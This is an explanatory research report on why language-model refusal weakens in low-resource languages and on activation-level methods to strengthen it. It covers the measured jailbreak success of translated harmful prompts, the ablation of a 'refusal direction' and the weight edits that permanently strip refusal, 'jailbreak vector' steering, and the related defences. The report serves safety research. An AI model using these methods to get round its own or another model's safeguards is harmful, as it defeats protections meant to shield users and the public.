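# Cross-lingual transfer of refusal learned through activation-level safety losses

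## Why refusal weakens in translation, and what it means to train on activations

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down requests for help with weapons, fraud or abuse while still answering ordinary ones. Developers do most of that training in English, but the models also learn dozens of other languages from web text before any safety training begins. As a result, they quite often answer requests in Swahili or Yoruba that they would decline in English. Cross-lingual transfer of refusal is the degree to which refusal learned in one language holds in another. The usual way to improve it is to train on more refusal text. Newer methods train on activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes between prompt and answer, in the hope that these depend less on language than the text does.

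### The size of the gap

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The drop from high-resource to low-resource languages was much larger for Qwen (85.6% to 28.8%) and Llama (83.5% to 32.5%) than for Gemma (94.5% to 70.3%). Refusal of harmless prompts stayed low in all three tiers, averaging 9.8% in low-resource languages. So the models still refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones in low-resource languages, but by a much smaller margin than in high-resource languages.

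The tiers are based on each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that serves as a rough proxy for training data. High-resource languages (German, Russian and Japanese, for example) each make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource languages (Korean, Hindi, Hebrew) between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The six low-resource languages here are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

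Two 2023 papers found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often when prompted in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot of only 15 prompts, in which ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. On MultiJail, a larger set of 315 prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages, the rate rose from 4.3% to 14.9% for ChatGPT and from 3.6% to 10.2% for GPT-4. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to under 1% of 520 instructions in English, but to 79% of them in at least one of several low-resource languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, for Zulu.

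Tier labels can mean different things in different papers. Deng and colleagues use the Common Crawl thresholds and classify Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, as low-resource. Yong and colleagues use a different index of data availability and place Bengali in the middle tier.

The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested are small and date from 2024. Results for newer and larger models are mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) translated 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, into 60 languages. The table gives the percentage of original English prompts that got a harmful answer, the average percentage for the translated prompts, and the percentage of closely matched harmless prompts that the model refused.

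| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

Olmo refuses less reliably outside English, as models did in 2023. Qwen3.5 has almost no gap on this test, and Llama-3.3 refuses least reliably in English. These results are averages over many languages, most of which may be better represented in training data than Yoruba or Khmer, and most of the prompts are direct requests. Still, weaker refusal outside English evidently results from how developers trained a particular model, not from translation itself.

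### Counting refusals

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, as scored by a judge, now usually another language model. Harmful refusal is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. In English the two add up to roughly 100%, but in low-resource languages many answers neither refuse nor help. When Yong and colleagues translated their prompts into Hmong, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 29% and refused only 5%. About two-thirds of its answers were unclear; for example, some identified the language or translated the request back into English. A low ASR in such a language may therefore mean that the model didn't understand the prompts.

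A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a safety result also needs harmless refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, a difference of 3.7 points. In Swahili it refused 22.9% of harmful prompts and 9.0% of harmless ones, a difference of 13.9 points. The higher refusal rate for harmful prompts in Yoruba is therefore not a sign of better protection, because refusal there depended little on whether the prompt was harmful.

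Judges also make errors. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked 600 of its verdicts by hand. It agreed with the human label 92.5% of the time, and it more often mistook answers for refusals than the reverse. Deng and colleagues used Google Translate to put the answers into English before GPT-4 judged them. The labels on the prompts can be wrong too. Native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample of the prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues generated. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so some of the apparent over-refusal in the table may be reasonable caution. Because every paper uses different prompts, judges and tiers, readers can safely compare ASR figures only within one paper.

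### Two ways to fail

The common explanation of the gap begins with the order of training. A model first learns to predict text from a huge multilingual collection, which is where it learns languages such as Swahili. Safety training comes later, on a much smaller and mostly English set. Yong and colleagues call the result mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's ability extends to languages that its safety training does not reach. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, similarly concludes that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably. It attributes this to uneven language coverage in the initial training, a shortage of preference data from native speakers and poor transfer of the model's internal representations of safety. It also lists a lack of culturally aware tests, though that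 seems more a reason why developers miss the problem than a cause of it.

None of this shows what goes wrong inside the model. A harmful prompt in Amharic might leave no internal trace of harm, or it might leave one that does not lead to a refusal. The model answers in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from its output, but they call for different repairs. The model needs to learn more about Amharic if the trace is missing, while an unused trace needs a better connection to what the model writes. Aziz and colleagues find that the trace often survives where refusal fails, which is much of the motivation for training on activations.

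### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the list has a few thousand entries. The vector then passes through a few dozen layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the vector, and then a small network, which processes each token separately, adds more (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible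 next token, selects one, appends it to the text and starts again.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the fixed numbers that determine what each layer adds, and they change only when someone trains or edits the model. Its activations are the values it computes afresh for every prompt. Training on activations still changes the weights, but the training procedure measures an error in the activations, or alters them, while calculating how to change the weights.

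### Finding a direction, removing it and adding it

An activation with a few thousand entries is a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that moving the point along a concept's direction strengthens or weakens that concept. Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. They did this at every layer and at each of the template tokens that follow the user's text, since by then the model has processed the whole request. They kept the candidate direction that best switched refusal off and on with little other effect.

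Aziz and colleagues use the same construction, read at the last token of the prompt, and scale the result to length 1:

v = (mean harmful − mean harmless) / ‖mean harmful − mean harmless‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. To see how far an activation h lies along v, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and sum the products. The usual notation for this is vᵀh, and the result is a single number, the score of the prompt. Two operations then change the activation. Removal takes out whatever part of h lies along v:

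h′ = h − v vᵀh

Addition pushes h along v by a chosen amount λ:

h′ = h + λv

A two-dimensional example illustrates both operations. Suppose harmful English prompts have a mean activation of (4, 5) and harmless ones a mean of (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean has a score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless mean has a score of 1.4. If a harmful prompt has activation (5, 5), its score is 7. Removal subtracts 7v = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. The part of the activation at right angles to v is unchanged. Now suppose the Khmer translation of a harmful prompt has activation (2, 2) and a score of 2.8. Adding v with λ = 4 moves the activation to (4.4, 5.2) and raises the score to 6.8, close to the harmful English mean of 6.4.

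When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at all layers and all tokens, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the unscaled difference of means at a single layer, the models refused harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga. A direction with both effects is called a refusal direction. Applying the same formula to the weight matrices that write into the residual stream makes the removal permanent. Krasnodebska and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, use this family of techniques to remove refusal from models before training it back in with refusal text across 12 European languages.

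*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, so the claim that refusal depends on a single direction has not held up in its simplest form. Steering along any of them, however, produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and refusing harmless prompts. The name "refusal direction" also needs qualifying. The direction is the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so it could also be called a harmfulness direction, and researchers use it as one when they test whether a model registers harm. In English, the harmful prompts are nearly always the ones the model refuses, so the subtraction alone cannot distinguish harm from refusal, and researchers must intervene on the direction to show that it affects what the model does.

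A separate measure, AUC, shows how well the scores distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. If two harmful prompts score 2.8 and 2.0 and two harmless ones score 2.4 and 0.7, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. Subtracting the same amount from all four scores doesn't change the AUC. But if the model refuses only when a score passes some fixed level, say 4, a uniform downward shift can end refusal in a language. Because a model can have a high AUC and still rarely refuse, AUC alone is not evidence that it is safe.

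### Training on text: SFT and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt x and a target answer y, for instance a refusal, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable:

SFT loss = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer y given the prompt x, and E is the average over the training examples. Since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of each token of the refusal.

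*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs a preferred answer, y⁺, and a dispreferred answer, y⁻, for every prompt. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer would be a refusal and the dispreferred one a harmful reply.

DPO loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

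The symbol π₀ stands for a frozen reference model, normally the model after SFT. Each fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability under π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a departure from the reference model counts. When training starts, both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful reply, then with β = 0.1 the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

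Every term in these two losses is the probability of a piece of text. Training changes activations because it changes the weights, but neither loss depends on which internal mechanism produces a refusal. On English examples, a mechanism that responds only to English wording can lower the loss as much as one that responds to harm in any language.

### Bringing activations into training

The most direct alternative is to compute the loss on the activations themselves. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, keep a frozen copy of the model, run harmful text through both versions, and penalise any similarity between their activations:

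loss on harmful text = max( 0, cos( h₀, h ) )

In this formula, h₀ is the activation in the frozen copy, h is the activation in the model being trained, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Another term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their old values. The harmful-text term has no target sentence, so it discourages harmful output without specifying what the model should write instead. A model trained this way may produce nonsense where an SFT model would decline politely, so the distinction between ASR and harmful refusal matters in practice. This group also includes losses that make the activations for translations of the same prompt more similar.

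It is also possible to keep the text loss and disturb the activations while computing it. In latent adversarial training, as Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, set it up, each step has two parts. An adversary first searches for a small vector δ which, added to the activations of the prompt, makes a harmful answer as probable as possible. The weights then change so that the model gives the refusal in spite of δ:

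choose δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to minimise loss( harmful answer | h + δ )

choose the weights to minimise loss( refusal | h + δ )

The limit ε stops the adversary from destroying the prompt. The target is still a refusal in words, as in SFT. This training may help across languages because a translated prompt also produces somewhat different activations at each layer from the English original. If that difference resembles the disturbances in training, the model might still refuse. The resemblance isn't guaranteed, because the adversary searches for the worst disturbance and a translation is not chosen that way.

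The remaining approach makes the text loss depend on a readout from a middle layer. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first train a small classifier that takes a middle-layer activation and returns a number z, an estimate of how harmful the request is. They then train the model on preferred and dispreferred answers with z as an extra input, so the loss uses π(y | x, z) instead of π(y | x). The model learns to refuse when z is high. Transfer to a new language then depends on how accurate the classifier is in that language. For a Swahili prompt, z gives the model a cue that does not depend on Swahili wording, but the cue misleads the model if z is wrong.

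This report counts all three as activation-level safety losses, but Lemofouet and colleagues classify methods differently. They distinguish methods that adapt the data, methods that change the training objective and methods that act directly on model internals. They class a loss on the agreement between activations in different languages as a change to the training objective, alongside DPO and its relatives. Their category of internal methods consists of interventions such as weight edits and transplanted layers, which may involve no training loss.

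### Three questions that are easy to merge

To test whether languages share a refusal direction, one can take v from English, remove it or add it while a trained model processes Thai text, and see whether refusal changes. Wang and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in many languages, and reported that the refusal direction transfers among languages in which the model already has safety training.

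Finding out whether safety training in English, or in a few high-resource languages, carries over to a held-out language requires a training run, because inspecting a finished model cannot answer the question. A held-out language is one that is absent from the safety data and appears only in the test.

Does training on activations work better than training on text when both have safety data in the language being tested? Answering this requires training once on activations and once on text, with the same data. The question would be worth asking even if refusal did not transfer between languages.

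A shared direction does not guarantee that training will transfer. Training may not use the direction, because a text loss rewards any change to the weights that produces refusals on the training prompts, including changes tied to surface features of the training language. A prompt may also not lie far enough along the direction to trigger refusal, like the Khmer prompt in the example, which scored 2.8. Finally, the direction is in the middle of the network, while the model produces its answer at the end. Yang and colleagues find that middle layers group prompts by meaning regardless of language, but later layers group them by language again. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, text-based training on English, Chinese and Korean brought ASR close to zero in those three languages but left it at about 50% in Swahili, even though the model had a shared space of meaning.

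SFT and DPO change the same weights as activation-level losses and may well strengthen a shared direction without targeting it, so successful transfer alone is not evidence in favour of training on activations. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on refusal text in many languages and report that languages missing from the training set improved almost as much as those in it. Transfer to a held-out language is easier after training on a broad mixture than after English-only training, because the mixture discourages reliance on any one language's wording. Even so, the result means that an activation-based method has to outperform a text-based one that also transfers.

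Training on activations may have less of an advantage over training on text when both methods have data in the target language. The main argument for activations is that they depend less on language, which matters most when data in the language is missing. Once the training set contains refusals in Swahili, a text loss can learn from them directly, so an activation method that did better on held-out languages might only match it or do worse. It is also possible that an activation loss does better only when it has target-language data. If each language had its own refusal direction, English-only training would transfer little, but an activation loss computed separately in each language might still produce more robust refusals than a text loss.

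A language is held out only if the method uses no data from it, not even a small amount. Aziz and colleagues run one version of their steering method with no examples in the target language and another that uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples to set a threshold. Neither version changes the model's weights, but the second still uses data from the target language, so it should be compared with text-based training that gets the same 64 examples.

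## One refusal direction in many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that different languages share a refusal mechanism within a model. The researchers took a refusal direction from prompts in one language and removed it while the model answered prompts in another. Refusal fell sharply in almost every language they tried. This matters for transfer because safety training in English would have little effect on refusal in Thai or Yoruba if each language had a separate mechanism.

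### Building PolyRefuse

Wang and colleagues started from the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues used. The harmful ones come from three public test sets (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023), and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Wang's team used Google Translate to translate the prompts into 13 languages: German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has the same content in English and all 13 translations, so differences between languages can't come from differences in topic.

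They can still come from bad translation. To check the translations, the team translated the harmful test prompts back into English and scored how closely their meaning matched the originals, with 100 as a perfect match. Dutch scored 91, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72, the lowest of the 11 languages checked. Some Yoruba prompts have probably lost part of their meaning, so a model that answers them may not be answering a harmful request.

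For each language, the team computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, using the same method as Arditi and colleagues. They discarded any candidate that changed the model's first-token probabilities too much, then used another 32 harmful prompts to pick the one whose removal reduced refusal most. They tested on 572 other harmful prompts.

Refusal was measured in two ways. For choosing directions, Wang and colleagues used a quick score that depends only on the first token of the reply:

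refusal score = log P(refusal tokens) − log P(all other tokens)

The refusal tokens are the words that typically start a model's refusals in that language, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. If their total probability is 0.8, the score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. The score is negative when the total probability is below 0.5. Before extracting a direction, the team dropped every harmful prompt with a negative score. The only harmful prompts used for each direction were therefore ones the model was already inclined to refuse, even in languages where it refuses few harmful prompts.

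For the test itself, WildGuard, an open moderation model, classified each full answer as a refusal or not, using an English translation where necessary. Wang and colleagues report the compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse. This differs slightly from ASR because an answer can count as compliance without being harmful. In one Korean example, Gemma-2-9B accepted a request for a campaign to shame overweight people but wrote one that encouraged a positive body image. Wang and colleagues describe such cases as a fairly small fraction of the total.

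### What counts as a safety-aligned language

The "safety-aligned languages" in the paper's title are those in which a model consistently refuses harmful prompts and resists attempts to bypass the refusal. The table gives compliance rates, in percent, for eight of the 14 languages before any intervention.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
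| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba is clearly misaligned, but the boundary between aligned and misaligned languages is otherwise loose. Wang and colleagues highlight rates above 10%, yet they treat German, Chinese and Thai, which all exceed 10% on Qwen, as safety-aligned. Whether a language counts as aligned also depends on the model. Korean looks safe in Gemma and much less so in Llama.

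### Removing one language's direction from another

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues took the refusal direction from English and removed it at all layers and tokens while models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families answered harmful prompts in every language. Compliance rose substantially in all the safety-aligned languages, even on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had refused reliably across languages. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from 57% to 87%, so most of its refusals in that language had depended on a direction found entirely in English.

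In the second experiment, the directions came from German, Chinese and Thai, which differ in script and language family. On Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, removing any of the three brought compliance close to or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Gemma's compliance also passed 90% in Yoruba. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian transferred well too. English therefore has no special role as a source, although the shared mechanism might still have formed mainly through English training.

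The Yoruba direction was the exception, with little effect in most other languages, particularly on Llama and Qwen. It transferred better on Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba. Yoruba was the only language in which the models rarely refused, so it was impossible to tell whether the weak transfer was specific to Yoruba or typical of such languages.

General damage to a model might also stop it from refusing, so the experiment needs a control. Wang and colleagues ran one in English on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the chosen direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5% to 68.0%. Removing a difference of means from another layer or token position left the refusal rate at 100% in one case and 55% in another, and lowered MMLU accuracy more. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the result, at least in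 English.

### Why translated requests still succeed

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel, as measured by cosine similarity. The similarity peaked at or near the layers they took the directions from (around layer 12 in Llama, 15 to 19 in Qwen and 19 to 23 in Gemma). This would explain why removing one language's direction works in another, since removing a vector also removes most of any vector nearly parallel to it.

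But a direction only connects two averages. Individual prompts may scatter so widely around those averages that the harmful and harmless groups overlap. To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all prompts is close to 1 for two compact, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

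| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Every model separates harmful from harmless prompts most clearly in English. Wang and colleagues conclude that translated harmful requests succeed because the separation in other languages is not clear enough, which weakens the signal to refuse. In their plots, the harmful prompts that escape refusal lie between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones that the model refuses, which is consistent with this explanation.

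They also tested whether a prompt's position in activation space has a causal effect on refusal. They computed a "jailbreak vector" by subtracting the average activation of harmful prompts the model refused from that of harmful prompts it complied with. Subtracting this vector from the activations of prompts the model had complied with reduced compliance from 100% to 25% or less in all six languages they tried, which did not include Yoruba. Adding it to the activations of refused prompts raised compliance from zero to between 20% and 38% on Qwen and Gemma, and to between 21% and 100% on Llama. Moving a prompt's activation can therefore cause or prevent refusal.

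The silhouette scores support the explanation less well. On Llama, Yoruba has better separation than German, 0.32 against 0.22, yet Llama complies with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen shows the same reversal. Only Gemma complies most in the language with the worst separation. Perhaps both groups of Yoruba prompts sit too low along the refusal direction on Llama and Qwen, so that the model separates them well but rarely refuses either.

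The silhouette score is also poorly suited to this purpose because it uses distances in all dimensions, including those unrelated to harm. Suppose two groups lie exactly 2 units apart along the refusal direction, without overlapping, but prompts within each group are typically 10 units apart in other directions. The distance between prompts in different groups is then about √(10² + 2²) = 10.2, so the silhouette is only (10.2 − 10) / 10.2, or about 0.02, even though the AUC along the refusal direction is a perfect 1. A low silhouette score therefore doesn't prove that a model has failed to register harm.

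### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments in three languages that PolyRefuse lacked. Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Farsi but written in Cyrillic. On a common scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Belarusian is in class 3, the same as Thai, while Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She is not a native speaker of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik, and is least confident about Bashkir.

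All of Ivanova's results come from one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, it complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova calls English safety-aligned, Belarusian partially aligned and the other three strongly misaligned. The Belarusian rate is not far from the smaller Qwen model's 21% compliance with harmful prompts in Thai, which Wang and colleagues count as aligned.

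Compliance after removal is hard to compare across these languages because of a ceiling effect. When a model already complies with 92% of harmful prompts in Tajik, removing a direction can add at most 8 percentage points. In English it can add 95. A small rise in Tajik might therefore mean that the direction had little influence, or that it controlled nearly all the refusal there was. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change by the room available for it:

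Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A Δ of 1 means that removal eliminated all remaining refusal, 0 means no change, and a negative value means the model refused more often afterwards. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, a gain of 7.1 points out of a possible 8.0. This gives Δ = 0.071 / 0.080 = 0.89, so removal eliminated nearly nine in ten of the refusals. The table gives percent compliance after each removal, with Δ in parentheses.

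| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.25) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

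The English direction works in every language tested, and the Belarusian one works well in all but Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that transfer varies in degree, and that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. Directions from some other languages apparently share the weakness of the Yoruba direction.

Her conclusion is slightly stronger than her results support, and it would be more accurate to call the Tajik direction weak and uneven. Removing it eliminated 63% of refusal in Belarusian and 30% in English, which is far too much to be noise. In English, compliance was 4.9% before removal, and the 95% confidence interval after removal was 29.6% to 37.2%.

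The values for Bashkir and Tajik prompts also need careful interpretation because few refusals remain to be removed. With 572 test prompts, 8% is about 46 refusals, so a change in two or three answers moves Δ by about 0.05. The value of 0.13 for the Belarusian direction on Bashkir prompts is within the range of chance, but the −1.30 for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts is not. Removing the Bashkir direction more than doubled the refusal rate in Bashkir, from 12% to 28%, when removing a refusal direction should lower it.

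### When similar directions have different effects

Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30. At that layer, the Belarusian direction is closely aligned with the English one, while the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverge substantially from it. The Bashkir direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the English one (cosine similarity of about −0.01). Wang and colleagues, in contrast, reported parallel directions, including for Yoruba.

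Similarity still does not reliably predict the effect of removing a direction. The Tajik direction is also nearly perpendicular to the English one at that layer, yet removing it produced the sizeable effects in English and Belarusian. Cosine similarity is also the same whichever language comes first, so it cannot by itself predict asymmetric transfer. Removing the English direction eliminated 81% of refusal in Bashkir, while removing the Bashkir direction eliminated 1% in English.

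The mismatch may be partly due to depth. When Ivanova compared directions across all layers, the Bashkir signal matched the English one best at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. She takes this to mean that something relevant to refusal exists in Bashkir and Tajik, but at a different depth from English. Sampling may also contribute, because a difference of means captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts, and when a model refuses only one harmful prompt in ten, refusal may be a small part of that difference. On this reading, the Bashkir vector is a poor estimate of the refusal direction, and Bashkir refusals use much the same direction as English ones.

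Her silhouette scores fit Wang and colleagues' explanation better than their own scores do. Separation is 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. This order is almost exactly the reverse of the order for compliance. With only five languages and one model, though, separation and compliance could both reflect how much text in each language the model saw in training.

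### What a shared direction implies for training

Removal experiments test what a model's existing refusals depend on, so they can't measure how many harmful prompts trigger refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt scores above 4 along a shared direction. Four harmful English prompts score 8, 7, 6 and 5, and their Tajik translations score 4.5, 3.5, 3 and 2.5. The model refuses all four in English and one in Tajik. Removing the direction sets every score to 0 and ends refusal in both languages, so Δ is 1 in both. By this test the direction is perfectly universal, although three of the four Tajik prompts scored too low to trigger refusal.

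Adding the direction reveals more about those prompts, because it shows whether the later layers would respond to a stronger signal. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. She emphasises that the effect is incomplete in Bashkir and Tajik, but it still removed slightly more than half of the compliance in each, so much of the mechanism works in languages where the model rarely uses it. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* similarly concludes that the refusal mechanism is present but that prompts in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa fail to activate it. It proposes imposing the English direction on the activations while the model runs, without retraining.

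Adding the refusal direction to every prompt can make a model refuse without teaching it to recognise harm. In the example, adding 2 to each score would make the model refuse all four Tajik prompts, but it would also raise a harmless prompt from 2.8 to 4.8 and make the model refuse that too. Arditi and colleagues saw the same refusal of harmless prompts in English. A fall in harmful compliance after the addition is therefore evidence that the refusal mechanism can respond, but not that the model can tell which Tajik prompts it should refuse.

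The same example shows why English-only training could fail even if every language used exactly the same direction. Training might make the later layers more sensitive, so that the model refuses at a score of 2.2 instead of 4. That would carry over to Tajik, but the model would also refuse the harmless prompt that scores 2.8, and any harmless examples in the training set would push the threshold back up. Training might instead raise the scores of harmful prompts, which would help in Tajik only if the increase did not depend on English wording. The English prompts in the example already score well above 4, so a loss computed on them would change the model little.

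These experiments also don't show whether refusal training in one language spreads to others. Wang et al. and Ivanova studied finished models, whose developers may have trained them on refusals in several languages. German and Chinese could share a direction because English training spread to both, or because separate training in each language strengthened the same existing feature. Removing the direction would give the same result in either case.

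Wang and colleagues suggest that better defences should increase the separation between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model, though they did not build or test one. The Yoruba results on Llama and Qwen are a reason for caution, since separation was better in Yoruba than in German but refusal was far worse. Training would also have to make the later layers use that separation to produce refusals.

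## Recognising harm without refusing it

A common explanation for weak refusal in low-resource languages is that models understand these languages too poorly to separate harmful prompts clearly from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues attribute this explanation to Wang and colleagues and to *The Hidden Space of Safety* (Verma and Bharadwaj, 2025), but consider it incomplete because a model can recognise harm and still not refuse.

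In this debate, a model recognises harm in a language if a simple readout of its activations can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in that language. It acts on the harm if it refuses. Neither term implies awareness. Aziz and colleagues call it a representation failure when the information about harm is missing, and an action failure when the information is present but does not produce a refusal.

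### Reading harm in six low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate to extend PolyRefuse to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each. They computed one harmfulness direction from the pooled activations of ten high-resource languages, then looked for the layer where removing it reduced refusal most. This was layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 20 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the direction at these layers cut refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The direction therefore affects refusal as well as correlating with harm.

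They scored prompts in the other 13 languages along the same direction without refitting it. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values in the six low-resource languages were far above chance. For several pairs of model and language, the AUC was high but the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts.

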